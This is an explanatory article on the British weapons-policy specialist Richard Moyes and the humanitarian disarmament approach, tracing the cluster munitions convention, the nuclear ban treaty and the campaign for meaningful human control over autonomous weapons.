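# Richard Moyes and the humanitarian disarmament approach to autonomous weapons

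## The cluster munitions ban and its negotiation outside the UN consensus forum, to 2008

Richard Moyes is a British specialist in weapons policy and a director of Article 36, a small advocacy organisation based mainly in the United Kingdom. It is named after the article of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to review new weapons. Moyes previously worked in bomb disposal, setting up and managing clearance projects for the charity Mines Advisory Group. He then became policy director of the campaigning organisation Landmine Action and co-chaired the Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of about 300 non-governmental organisations that pressed for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions.

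The coalition practised what its members call humanitarian disarmament, which means making weapons law to prevent and repair human suffering rather than to balance military power between states. In *Breaking New Ground* (2009), Docherty contrasted this approach with Cold War arms treaties, whose makers cared more about international security than about protecting individuals.

The usual UN forum for such questions is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Every state present must accept a new protocol before it can pass, as the Heritage Foundation's *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions* explains, so a single objector can block it. The rule's attraction is that any agreement reached under it has the consent of the big military powers. States now also use the CCW to discuss autonomous weapons,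 which, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. Moyes has worked on these weapons for more than a decade, using methods that he and his colleagues first tried on much cruder devices.

The campaign against landmines was a model for those methods. In 1996 the CCW's parties adopted a protocol on mines that many governments thought weak. Canada and a group of like-minded states then left the forum, opened talks that did not require consensus, and worked with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. These talks produced a 1997 treaty that bans antipersonnel mines outright and obliges its parties to clear them.

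### The weapon and the stalled talks

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters dozens or hundreds of smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Armed forces wanted it for attacking airfields and columns of tanks, but near a town it hits civilians as well as soldiers. Submunitions that fail to explode lie in fields and can go off when somebody disturbs them. The worst case is Laos, where, according to Xinhua's *Laos calls for shared humanitarian responsibility to heal wounds of war* (2026), around 270 million submunitions fell between 1964 and 1973 and roughly 30 per cent failed to explode, leaving an estimated 80 million in the ground.

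Existing law did not settle whether cluster munitions were permissible. The strongest legal objection, as the United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions* sets out, was that their effects are indiscriminate. Governments with stockpiles answered that the general rules of war were adequate because they required commanders to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage in each attack. On that view, critics who wanted a ban had to show that the harm would outweigh the advantage in practically every situation. Seven states had proposed a ban in 1974, without success. The CCW's parties took up the subject in 2001 and, after two years of talks, agreed on a protocol covering unexploded ordnance in general. It did not address the harm at the moment of attack, and it qualified its duties with phrases such as "as soon as feasible".

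Moyes's early contribution was to ask how much the governments that invoked this balance knew. In 2005 Landmine Action published *Out of Balance*, edited by Moyes, in which Brian Rappert, an academic at the University of Exeter, examined what the British government had done to understand the weapon. Between 1990 and 2005 the government had made no practical assessment of the humanitarian effects of its own cluster munitions in combat, and its disposal teams had not gathered the basic data needed to calculate a failure rate. Officials continued to quote low rates from trials. In the same year the Pentagon's Defense Science Board also criticised the available figures, calling them inconsistent and largely anecdotal. Rappert's finding was modest but damaging, because a government that had never measured civilian harm could not credibly claim to have weighed it.

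During the war in Lebanon in July and August 2006, Israel fired about four million submunitions into the south of the country, most of them in the last 72 hours, when it knew that a ceasefire was imminent. UN officials first estimated that a million, or one in four, had failed to explode. Docherty records that deminers later halved that estimate, which implies a failure rate of about one in eight. By January 2009 the duds had killed or injured 320 civilians and deminers.

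The CCW's parties met for a review conference that November. Sweden read out a declaration by 25 states calling for an agreement to ban the use of cluster munitions among civilians, and to ban altogether the types that posed serious humanitarian hazards. Britain, having negotiated privately with China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, proposed only another meeting of experts to consider how existing law applied. Borrie's history of the negotiations, *Unacceptable Harm* (2009), describes how the British text prevailed. No state at either end of the argument wanted to defend the European Union's compromise, and the United States indicated that it would accept the British wording only if nobody changed it. The Cluster Munition Coalition called the outcome a "formula for future failure of the CCW". Norway had prepared for this result, and on the second-to-last day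 its foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced that Norway would hold its own conference.

### From Oslo to Dublin

The Norwegians invited only some states, seeking enough to get a process moving and some that would lend it weight. Borrie reports that they wanted Britain to attend because its presence would reassure other European members of NATO, although they knew that attending would give Britain a chance to influence the outcome. In February 2007, 46 states adopted the Oslo Declaration, which committed them to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. The treaty would prohibit cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians" and include duties to clear land and help victims.

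The coalition had to reorganize quickly. Its leaders thought it was top-heavy, good at talking to officials but short of national campaigns. Its steering committee held a strategy meeting in January 2007. The landmine campaign, which had those national branches, added cluster munitions to its own mandate and joined as what Borrie calls a "coalition within a coalition". The Norwegian government helped fund this work, as it did Borrie's history. The Oslo process was designed as a close partnership between sponsoring states and campaigners, so much of the record comes from people who wanted the treaty.

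The small core group of organising states presented a first draft for discussion in Lima in May 2007. States affected by the weapon met in Belgrade in October, where survivors spoke. The Vienna conference in December took place during a technical dispute over the M85, a self-destructing Israeli submunition that Britain also stocked. The M85 was the strongest candidate for exemption from a ban, because trials had put its failure rate at about 1 per cent. Norwegian People's Aid, working with the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, studied its use in Lebanon and found a failure rate in the order of 10 per cent. They also pointed out that even a 1 per cent rate would have left 40,000 duds after a bombardment of that size.

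Trials could be wrong by a factor of ten because failure depends not only on the fuze but also on soft ground, vegetation and how troops fire the weapon, and a test range controls for most of these. Some governments had also averaged widely scattered results into one reassuring figure. The Lebanese figure comes from one war and one investigation, by an organisation that favoured a ban, so 10 per cent is best treated as a rough estimate. It was still enough to undermine the case for exempting weapons because of a promised failure rate.

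The hardest bargaining before Dublin took place in Wellington in February 2008. States calling themselves "like-minded", including France, Germany, Japan and Britain, wanted exemptions and the freedom to operate alongside allies who kept the weapon. Some proposed exempting munitions solely because they had few submunitions or were highly reliable. The coalition campaigned against all these demands. The organisers left their draft unchanged and put the rival proposals in a separate compendium. Governments signed a declaration committing them to negotiate in Dublin.

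There, from 19 to 30 May, Moyes was the coalition's lead advocate on definitions. The coalition campaigned under a slogan of no exceptions, no delays and no loopholes. Campaigners had worked alongside the organising states on the landmine treaty, but the coalition went further, sending hundreds of people to the Oslo process meetings and taking an active part in the negotiating room. On 28 May the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, announced that Britain would give up all its cluster munitions, including the M85. Two days later 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions without dissent. The Acronym Institute recounts that delegates stood and cheered, and that many turned to applaud the survivors in the hall.

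### Who had to prove what

Moyes and Rappert argued in 2009 that the most important reason for this success was how the negotiators defined the weapon. In the CCW, states had treated cluster munitions as lawful until proven otherwise, so critics had to make the case against particular types. In the Oslo process, negotiators treated the whole category as unacceptable from the start, and a government that wanted to keep a type had to justify exempting it. Dunworth (2020), in *Humanitarian Disarmament Consolidated*, likewise writes that the treaty's definition "essentially reversed the burden of proof".

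The documents support this, though the shift came later than the campaign's retellings sometimes suggest. The Oslo Declaration promised to ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm", which left open the possibility that some did not, and several governments signed on that understanding. The shift came with the later drafts of the treaty. By early 2008 the text covered every munition designed to release explosive submunitions, then listed exclusions: dispensers of flares and smoke, devices with electrical effects, and a third item that the drafters had left blank. Anyone who wanted an exemption had to fill in the blank and persuade the other negotiators to accept it.

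The achievement was limited in two ways. First, Moyes and Rappert themselves noted that military necessity got little attention in the Oslo process, largely because the states that used the weapon rarely offered a sustained argument for it. The United States, Russia, China and Israel stayed away from the negotiations, so the new burden of proof fell on governments that were already half willing to give way. Second, the standard of proof in the final text depends on what a munition is "designed" to do and what it is "equipped" with, which the manufacturer determines. The text does not require evidence of how the munition performs in war.

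### The exemption for weapons that find their own targets

The blank became Article 2(2)(c), which sets five conditions for exempting a munition from the ban. Their purpose is to avoid indiscriminate effects across an area and the risks from unexploded submunitions. The munition must contain fewer than ten submunitions, each weighing more than four kilograms and designed to detect and engage a single target object. Each submunition must also have an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic feature that deactivates it if that mechanism fails.

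The first three conditions deal with area effect, and the last two deal with duds. Moyes explained in a July 2008 paper that the weight limit stops designers from miniaturising submunitions to pack more into one container and spread them more widely. Negotiators had no scientific basis for the figures of ten and four, but chose them taking into account what engineers could build then or soon.

Few munitions passed the test. Docherty lists three: the German SMArt-155, the French and Swedish BONUS, and the American SADARM, which had already been discontinued. All are artillery shells that carry two submunitions each. Each submunition descends over the target area, scans the ground with its sensors and fires when it detects something like an armoured vehicle. The American Sensor Fuzed Weapon works on a similar principle but carries more submunitions, and the treaty bans it. The M85 also fails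 the test, because each shell holds dozens of them, each is far below the minimum weight, and none can detect a target.

The negotiators of 2008 counted a sensor that picks the target as a safeguard. This was consistent with the treaty's reasoning, since a weapon that hits a single vehicle is plainly an improvement on one that scatters explosives at random. But a BONUS shell also comes close to the definition of an autonomous weapon, because the gun crew choose the area and the moment, and the device selects which object in that area to strike. Nobody in Dublin had reason to treat this as the harm. When Moyes later argued for meaningful human control over weapons, he needed an objection that the cluster munition campaign had not supplied, and a sceptical government could cite this clause as evidence that target detection protects civilians.

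The exemption gives that argument only limited support. The general rules of war still apply to a munition excluded from the definition, and can make some uses of it unlawful. The clause also permits sensors only alongside strict limits on number and size. Moyes himself valued the clause for its condemnation of area effect, which he told Docherty was a "huge benchmark" for judging other explosive weapons. He and Rappert soon applied that benchmark, arguing that artillery and large bombs in towns raise the same objection.

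A second concession worried the campaigners more. Article 1 forbids parties to assist anyone with a banned act. NATO members asked what would happen to their officers in joint operations with the United States, and late in the Dublin talks the negotiators added Article 21. Its first half obliges parties to urge other states to join and to discourage them from using the weapon. Its second half lets parties take part in military operations with states outside the treaty that might use cluster munitions, provided that they do not use the weapon themselves or expressly request its use when the choice of munition is theirs alone. Docherty thought that the second half could, on some readings, contradict the ban on assistance. According to Borrie's *Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08* (2012), American diplomatic cables leaked later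 support the view that Washington manufactured the issue of joint operations to slow its allies down. If so, Article 21 was a significant concession to the United States, which had refused to attend the negotiations.

### The treaty's record

Ninety-four states signed the convention in Oslo in December 2008. It took effect in August 2010 with 38 full parties and had 100 by 2016, according to the Cluster Munition Monitor (2016). Growth has since slowed, and the total is now a little over 110. Meanwhile, the CCW's parties kept negotiating a weaker protocol that the United States and Russia might have accepted. The talks collapsed in late 2011, when more than 50 states, most of them members of the new convention, refused to join a consensus on the protocol. They used the consensus rule to protect the convention, which they had negotiated outside the CCW because of that same rule five years earlier.

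Campaigners never expected the main military powers to sign. They relied on stigma, the political and reputational damage that comes from having or using a weapon widely seen as unacceptable. Krepon (2013), an American arms control analyst, thought stigma would work even on states outside the treaty, because a major power that avoids a "branded" weapon but will not renounce it ends up in an awkward limbo, and its leadership suffers. Later events give this view some support. The last American manufacturer of cluster munitions stopped making them in 2016, even though its product, the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, was one of the most carefully designed weapons the treaty forbids.

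The war in Ukraine showed the limits of the stigma against cluster munitions. Both sides have used them since February 2022, Russian forces above all, according to IALANA (2023), an international association of lawyers against nuclear arms. In July 2023 the United States announced that it would send its own to Ukraine, and it did so despite considerable criticism, some of it from allies. The prospect of its partner running out of artillery ammunition outweighed the damage to its reputation.

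Lithuania's withdrawal from the treaty in March 2025 was more troubling. It was the first state to leave, and it said it might need cluster munitions against a Russian invasion. Lithuania and four other states that border Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland) have also withdrawn from the landmine treaty. The stigma seems to have lasted best among governments that did not expect to fight a large land war, and some of the original European signatories may have given up cluster munitions because they thought they would never want them.

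The remaining parties held their third review conference in Vientiane, Laos, in September 2026. They adopted a new five-year action plan, which goes further than earlier ones on climate and the environment, according to CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026). The parties had long disagreed over whether to condemn all use by anyone or to spare states that had never joined. Human Rights Watch (2021) had called the resistance to a general condemnation unjustified and contrary to the treaty's spirit. Heng Ratana, the head of Cambodia's mine action centre, told reporters afterwards that the Vientiane conference had condemned any use by any party under any circumstances.

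In Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026), Ratana accuses Thailand, which has never joined the convention, of firing between six and seven million submunitions onto Cambodian territory. The count comes from one side of a border conflict, but if it is roughly right, it exceeds what Israel fired into Lebanon in 2006. He names the M85 as one of the types used.

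## The nuclear ban treaty made without the nuclear-armed states, 2011–2017

Moyes founded Article 36 in 2011 with Thomas Nash, the first coordinator of the Cluster Munition Coalition. Nash had earlier worked for the foreign ministries of New Zealand and Canada, according to openDemocracy's *Thomas Nash*. In a 2014 interview with UNA-UK, a charity that promotes the United Nations in Britain, Nash said that he and Moyes wanted to take up new subjects and could see no existing organisation that would let them work on whichever weapon needed attention.

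Some of their former partners were already thinking about nuclear weapons. *The Diplomacy of Resistance* (Ritchie and Egeland, 2018) traces the new approach to a series of lunches in 2009 and 2010 among people who had worked together on the Oslo process. They had concluded that nuclear disarmament depended on governments no longer regarding the weapon as legitimate, or even prestigious, and not on another technical fix. Minor (2016), of Article 36, wrote in *Changing the discourse on nuclear weapons* that the effort deliberately followed the logic of humanitarian disarmament.

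The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) campaigned for the treaty. Its founders launched it in Melbourne in 2007 and were inspired by the landmine campaign, according to ICAN's *About the campaign*. A Norwegian grant helped it open a Geneva office in 2011, according to the National Museum of Australia's *ICAN wins Nobel Peace Prize*. Nash held Article 36's seat on ICAN's steering group.

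Moyes's share of the work is hard to separate from his colleagues'. He wrote the first full case for the treaty, Article 36's *Banning nuclear weapons*, with Nash and Maya Brehm in February 2013. In May 2014 he, Nash and Ray Acheson, of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, published a longer one, Article 36's *A treaty banning nuclear weapons*. The briefing paper of October 2013, the clearest statement of the argument, has no named author. Article 36 credits Moyes with a "key role" in the treaty's development, and Ritchie and Egeland count the organisation among the groups funded for nuclear work because they had been effective elsewhere. Neither judgement is fully independent, since the first is Article 36's own and Ritchie had also written a paper for the organisation.

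### Why leave the possessors out

The main existing law was the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), forbids its other parties from acquiring nuclear weapons, and obliges all parties, under Article VI, to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons outside the treaty. The Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body where such negotiations would normally take place, works by consensus and had been deadlocked for about fifteen years.

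Article 36's *Banning nuclear weapons without the nuclear armed states* (2013) argues for a ban that does not depend on the nuclear-armed states, because any treaty that requires their participation gives them the power to block it, whereas the other states can finish a treaty of their own. The paper concedes that this seems counterintuitive at first. Article 36 hoped that changing the law would alter the conditions in which governments decide whether to keep, renew or acquire nuclear weapons, but did not expect the treaty to eliminate them by itself.

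Acheson, Nash and Moyes compared this with two rival proposals. A treaty that banned only the use of nuclear weapons would give states without them almost nothing to do, and might make possession without use look acceptable. A full convention with a timetable for dismantling every arsenal, which ICAN had originally favoured, would need the nuclear-armed states to lead the talks. A simple ban could take effect among willing states straight away. Its parties could settle the details of dismantling later, so reluctant governments could not cite a technical clause as their reason for staying out.

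### Five kinds of pressure

The October 2013 paper sets out five ways a ban would affect states that refused to join, the first of which is legal clarity. Tony Blair, as British prime minister, had told Parliament in 2007 that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave Britain the right to possess nuclear weapons. After a ban, a British government would have to explain why it rejected a rule that treated nuclear weapons like chemical and biological weapons. The treaties on those weapons were the nearest legal model, but the idea of shifting the burden of justification onto states that keep a weapon came from the cluster munitions talks. This shift puts less pressure on governments outside the nuclear ban, because they have to satisfy only their own voters and allies, not other negotiators.

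The second mechanism, stigma, came from the landmine treaty as well as the older bans. Acheson, Nash and Moyes pointed out that the United States had never joined the landmine treaty, yet had not used, produced or transferred antipersonnel mines since 1997. That precedent weakened in 2024, when the United States sent such mines to Ukraine. It was also never a close match for nuclear weapons, because an army can find a substitute for mines more easily than a government that believes in nuclear deterrence can find one for its warheads.

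The idea of limiting investment came directly from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Campaigners had persuaded some governments that its ban on assistance also covered finance. Miriam Struyk of the Dutch peace organisation PAX said in a Future of Life Institute podcast, recorded with Moyes in mid-2017, that this had reduced the capital available to producers and that one defence company had given up cluster munitions because of trouble with its financiers. Article 36 wanted the nuclear treaty to forbid investment explicitly. The negotiators left that out, so whether the treaty bans investment again depends on how each party reads the word "assist".

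The same ban on assistance was meant to complicate military cooperation. A party could refuse to let nuclear weapons through its ports or territory, and an ally of the United States that joined would have to give up any part in planning their use. Five NATO members (Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey) had American nuclear weapons on their soil. Acheson, Nash and Moyes argued that a state could join the treaty and remain in NATO. They cited New Zealand, which refused to admit nuclear-armed or nuclear-powered ships. The United States suspended their alliance in the 1980s as a result, but New Zealand later regained full military ties without lifting its ban on the ships. The nuclear treaty has no equivalent of Article 21 of the cluster munitions convention, which protects joint operations, so it is stricter and harder for an ally to join.

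Finally, regular meetings under the treaty would build a community of governments, international organisations and campaigners that could keep up the pressure. The landmine and cluster munitions treaties already worked this way.

### From the impact conferences to a vote

The diplomacy began at the 2010 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where a small group of states, most prominently Austria, Mexico, Norway and Switzerland, got all the parties to acknowledge that any use of nuclear weapons would have catastrophic humanitarian consequences. Sixteen states expanded on this in a joint statement in 2012, and by 2015 more than 150 had backed a version of the statement.

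The evidence came from three conferences on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, held in Oslo in March 2013 and in Nayarit, Mexico, and Vienna in 2014. Campaigners could not survey a recent battlefield as they had in Lebanon, so they relied on survivors of the 1945 atomic bombings, records of nuclear tests, and modelling. A study by ICAN's British members estimated that one 100-kiloton warhead over Manchester would kill 81,000 people and injure 212,000 within a minute. The five recognised nuclear powers boycotted the Oslo meeting. In a press release carried by Pressenza, Moyes argued that if states could discuss the harm without Britain, they could also negotiate a ban without it.

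The conferences had no power to make a treaty. The General Assembly convened a working group on nuclear disarmament in 2013, and set up a second after the 2015 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document. The second group, which met in Geneva in 2016, recommended negotiations on a ban, and each step from then on went to a vote.

| Date | Body and decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
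|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Working group recommends negotiations | 68 | 22 | 13 |
| October 2016 | General Assembly's First Committee approves the mandate | 123 | 38 | 16 |
| December 2016 | Full General Assembly adopts the mandate | 113 | 35 | 13 |
| July 2017 | Negotiating conference adopts the treaty | 122 | 1 | 1 |

Before the October vote, according to Ritchie and Egeland, American officials privately told NATO allies to oppose the mandate because a ban could delegitimise nuclear deterrence. The negotiations took place in New York in March, June and July 2017 under the Assembly's rules, which allow a two-thirds majority to decide substantive matters. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part. The negotiations produced the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, or nuclear ban treaty. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, cast the only vote against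 it, and Singapore abstained. ICAN received the Nobel Peace Prize that autumn.

In the Oslo process, Norway had chosen the first participants in 2007, and a core group of governments had controlled the draft. A General Assembly mandate instead gives every UN member a seat, but its supporters must first win a majority with their opponents present and voting. Acheson, Nash and Moyes had compared the two routes in 2014 without choosing between them. A process run by host states is more flexible, but it needs extra money and can be criticised for bypassing the proper forum. The Assembly is familiar to all governments, and it had adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 after a few states blocked the text at a conference that required consensus.

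The UN route suited a ban on nuclear weapons because regional treaties had already placed 115 countries in nuclear-weapon-free zones, which put a majority within reach before anyone drafted a resolution. Ritchie and Egeland add that the UN's authority made the result harder to dismiss, and that less powerful states had long experience of using their numbers there. However, the General Assembly could not bind states that stayed out of the treaty, and in that respect its mandate gave the campaigners no more than Oslo had.

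### Victims and contaminated land

The February 2013 report proposed treaty principles that covered only prohibition, elimination and verification. By May 2014 Acheson, Nash and Moyes had added duties to help victims and decontaminate land, building on the law that the conventional weapons campaigns had produced. Past nuclear tests had left extensive damage for such duties to cover. The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, and the Soviet Union tested 456 at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan between 1949 and 1989. Article 36's *Nuclear Weapons* lists the inclusion of these duties among the aims the organisation pursued with partners at the negotiations. Article 36 worked on putting the duties into practice until 2024.

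Under Articles 6 and 7 of the treaty, each party must help victims under its jurisdiction and take steps to clean up contaminated areas, and other parties must help if they can. A party that has used or tested nuclear weapons has a responsibility to assist the affected states. No such country has joined, so this responsibility binds no one, and Kazakhstan bears the primary duty to address the damage at Semipalatinsk. At the treaty's first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, governments agreed to help communities harmed by testing but put off creating an international trust fund that would spread the cost, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

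### Objections and results

Critics object that the treaty has no nuclear-armed members and so doesn't bind any state that has the weapons it bans. Article 36 had already argued that a treaty's membership grows as its norms gain acceptance, and that China and France had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for many years before joining. Acheson, quoted in The Nation, has said that the treaty was a way to attack the system of nuclear weapons indirectly, because the nuclear-armed states were not interested in disarmament.

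The treaty took effect in January 2021. Kawasaki (2026), in *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*, counted 75 parties in September 2026 and another 25 states that had signed but not ratified. Together they make up a majority of the world's states, but fewer than the 122 that voted for the text. They include no nuclear-armed state and no NATO member. Most of the parties had already renounced nuclear weapons under other treaties, so the total is a better measure of support for the ban than of change in policy. By contrast, Britain and other states that owned cluster munitions took part in the Dublin talks and then destroyed their stocks.

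A second objection is that the ban competes with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and might weaken it. In 2013 France, Britain and the United States dismissed the early humanitarian meetings as distractions from existing commitments. Article 36 answered that a ban would help to carry out Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that states could belong to both treaties. The critics' fear has not come true. The treaty's 2015 review conference failed two years before the ban existed, the 2022 one failed because Russia rejected the final text, and no state has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in favour of the ban. But Article 36 also predicted that a ban would draw states more strongly towards the Non-Proliferation Treaty's disarmament goals, and there is little sign of that. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) describes continuing divisions after the 2026 review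 conference over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

The hardest objection to answer is that stigma cannot change the policy of a government that believes its survival depends on deterrence. Acheson, Nash and Moyes admitted that some states might largely ignore new norms when they saw vital interests at stake. They took the nuclear-armed states' hostility as evidence that a ban would hurt those states, and the American lobbying of 2016 supports this view insofar as it shows that Washington feared a ban would have some effect.

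The treaty's effect on nuclear arsenals is hard to see. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the world had about 14,900 nuclear warheads in early 2017 and 12,200 in early 2025, but the number fell mostly because the United States and Russia dismantled warheads they had already retired. China's arsenal roughly doubled over the same period, to at least 600.

The financial evidence is more mixed. In 2013 PAX and ICAN found 298 financial institutions with about $314 billion invested in 27 companies that helped produce nuclear weapons. Their report of early 2025 found 260 institutions with about $514 billion in the shares and bonds of 24 companies. The counts are not strictly comparable, and some investors had reasons other than the treaty for avoiding these companies. Norway's state pension fund, for example, adopted guidelines against nuclear weapons producers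 in 2004. Even so, somewhat fewer institutions now seem to have much more money in the industry, so the treaty does not appear to have created the commercial pressure that Article 36 had in mind.

In the 2017 podcast, Moyes said that nobody should expect the treaty to bring sudden disarmament, and that it would work gradually by changing how people argue and decide about nuclear weapons. That is a reasonable account of how norms spread, but it sets no date by which anyone could judge it wrong. When the treaty's first review conference opened in New York, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned that nuclear risks were rising and urged more states to ratify, as allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reports. The conference closed with a joint declaration, according to Nippon.com's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

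Article 36 had expected the pressure to affect the nuclear powers' friends and allies as well as the powers themselves. Austria, Norway and Switzerland paid for its February 2013 report, but only Austria has joined the treaty. Switzerland voted for the text in 2017 but has not joined. Norway had hosted the first impact conference, but its government changed later in 2013, and in 2016 it voted against the negotiating mandate.

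## Applying the approach to autonomous weapons, 2012–2021

Moyes and his colleagues made their first public case against autonomous weapons in 2012, before the nuclear impact conferences began. They started with a complaint about how states applied the Article 36 rule, which requires states to check that new weapons are lawful. In *The roles of civil society in the development of standards*, Rappert, Moyes and colleagues (2012) concluded that many governments did not carry out this duty at all. More than thirty years after states adopted the rule, only seven seemed to have formal review procedures that outsiders could read about. Another three probably had procedures but published nothing about them.

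The reviews that did take place were narrow. Officials tended to ask whether a treaty already banned that category of weapon, and gave less thought to general rules that were harder to interpret. Some governments left the whole question to military lawyers. Most did not review a weapon again after seeing its effects in battle, and they generally worked in secret. The four authors knew of few, if any, cases in which a state had found a problem in its own review and then pressed for a new international rule.

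Timing made this worse. The authors cited a dilemma described by David Collingridge, a theorist of technology. Controls are easy to introduce early, when nobody can yet show harm, but hard to introduce later, when the harm is plain but careers and budgets depend on the technology. Campaigners had tackled landmines and cluster munitions late, when they could cite casualty figures, but they would have to act on autonomous weapons early, without such figures.

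The article listed five things that civil society could do: gather information, analyse it, frame the problem, redefine the terms of debate, and speak for the people affected. It also acknowledged limits, such as that charities often have no clear mandate to speak for victims. As one way to redefine the debate, it suggested treating new weapons like medical drugs, with open testing before use and monitoring afterwards. A British government committee had proposed something similar for tear gas after its use in Northern Ireland in the late 1960s.

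Moyes and Nash (2012) also criticised the standing disarmament forums, arguing that, apart from the problem of consensus, constant meetings used up the time and money officials needed to start anything better. They urged campaigners to organise at once for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, though they granted that this might "sound like science fiction today". The political scientist Charli Carpenter, in Duck of Minerva's *Networks in Arms* (2012), identified Article 36 as the first international non-governmental organisation to call officially for such a ban.

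### What the campaigners carried over

The first step in applying the approach was to form a coalition. Human Rights Watch published a report on autonomous weapons in November 2012, and the blog Duck of Minerva predicted that the organization would lead a coalition including many of its partners from the landmine and cluster munition campaigns. Stop Killer Robots launched in London in April 2013 with one shared demand, a pre-emptive ban, and Article 36 joined its steering committee.

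*'Targeting Lethal Weapons'* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) argues that a small group of professionals moves between disarmament organisations and steers them towards issues that suit the group's expertise and career ambitions. That may explain why the same methods reappeared so quickly, but it doesn't show whether they suited the new weapon.

At least at first, the burden of proof also worked as it had in the Oslo process. Campaigners called for a ban on the whole category, so a government that wanted to keep some part of it would have to argue for an exemption. They also meant to settle the definition during negotiations. In a policy note of November 2019, Moyes wrote that exact definitions could wait until enough governments and organisations shared a view of how a treaty should be built.

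Partnership with willing states was harder to reproduce. The Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland funded a project on practical forms of human control, and Moyes took part in its June 2019 workshop (SIPRI 2020), but no government did what Norway had done in 2007. The campaigners stayed with the CCW as it held informal talks from 2014 and later set up an expert group. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* points out that their predecessors had left after one failed review conference.

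### Meaningful human control

The 2012 article suggested three ways to frame the problem: autonomous weapons might kill the wrong people, might leave nobody properly accountable, and might violate an assumption that humans control lethal decisions. From 2013, Article 36 developed the third into a demand for "meaningful human control". The word "meaningful" mattered because governments could easily promise some sort of control. An operator who approves every target suggested on a screen, without the time or information to disagree, has only nominal control.

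The phrase "meaningful human control" served much the same purpose in this campaign as "unacceptable harm" had in the Oslo process on cluster munitions. A government could endorse it without first agreeing which weapons failed the test, and discussion could then turn to what the test required. The phrase also named something to protect, which was useful when campaigners had no destruction to photograph. Any state developing such a weapon would have to explain how people remained in control of it.

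By 2019, according to Moyes, the CCW talks had produced broad agreement that some form of human control was necessary. But governments often preferred their own terms for it. The CCW's documents refer to "human-machine interaction", and Britain promised "context-appropriate human involvement". Minor told a British parliamentary inquiry in April 2023, in Article 36's *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, that the British phrase seemed close in content to meaningful human control but lacked detail.

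The Oslo process had a deadline, so negotiators had to decide what "unacceptable harm" meant. The CCW did not force states to make a similar decision about human control, so they could keep agreeing with the idea indefinitely without defining it.

### The warning about "partition"

Moyes thought that governments might not need a machine that could reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, which many campaigners argued no machine could do. He described a simpler approach at a Norwegian Red Cross event during the September 2012 meeting of the cluster munition treaty's parties, and Article 36's *Autonomous weapons* later set it out in more detail. A commander marks off an area and a period of time, which Moyes called a partition, and vouches that whatever the weapon attacks inside it will be a lawful target. The weapon can then be very crude and might fire at any human shape.

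As military precedents, Moyes cited free-fire zones, fenced minefields, and munitions whose sensors choose a target within a search area that the commander has positioned. The last group includes the type of shell that negotiators in Dublin had exempted from the cluster munitions ban.

His example was a building known to contain only enemy fighters. Sending in an autonomous weapon for a few minutes would be hard to call illegal, and many people would prefer it to shelling the building or risking soldiers' lives. But once states accept this small partition, Moyes saw no clear basis for refusing larger ones. Governments would say they had weighed the risks case by case, as they had said for years about cluster munitions. He concluded that states should explicitly prohibit autonomous weapons.

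The argument has the usual weakness of slippery-slope arguments, since the existing duty to avoid disproportionate civilian harm becomes harder to meet as the area grows. States have also reversed course before. The CCW allowed landmines within marked areas, and most countries later banned antipersonnel mines altogether, but only after they had injured many people.

### Target profiles

Moyes returned to the problem in August 2019 in Article 36's *Target profiles*. He began by distinguishing sensor-based weapons from ordinary shells, which a gunner fires at a chosen place and time. The user of a sensor-based weapon instead chooses a type of thing to strike, and the weapon strikes when and where its sensors register a match. The target profile is the set of conditions that counts as a match.

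The profile of a typical antipersonnel mine is simply anything that presses on it with a weight of more than 10 kilograms. For an anti-vehicle mine, the figure might be 150 kilograms. Other weapons have profiles based on the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle, the sound of a ship or the radar signature of a missile. A profile only approximates the designer's intended target. The antipersonnel mine is meant for soldiers, but a child or a farm animal also fits its profile.

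This approach puts very different weapons in one category, including some that navies have relied on for decades. Sari (2026) describes the American Phalanx gun, which can search for, track and fire at a threat without operator input during the engagement. Moyes accepted that such systems could be tolerable. He wanted a broad category so that states could discuss what made some weapons in it worse than others.

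One of his examples is a munition that detects the heat of vehicle engines. Suppose, with invented figures, that three armoured vehicles will use a road in the next ten minutes and that one civilian car passes every ten minutes on average. The munition fires once, at the first engine it detects. If the four vehicles arrive in random order, it has a three in four chance of hitting an armoured one. The commander can improve those odds by watching the road and waiting for the car to pass.

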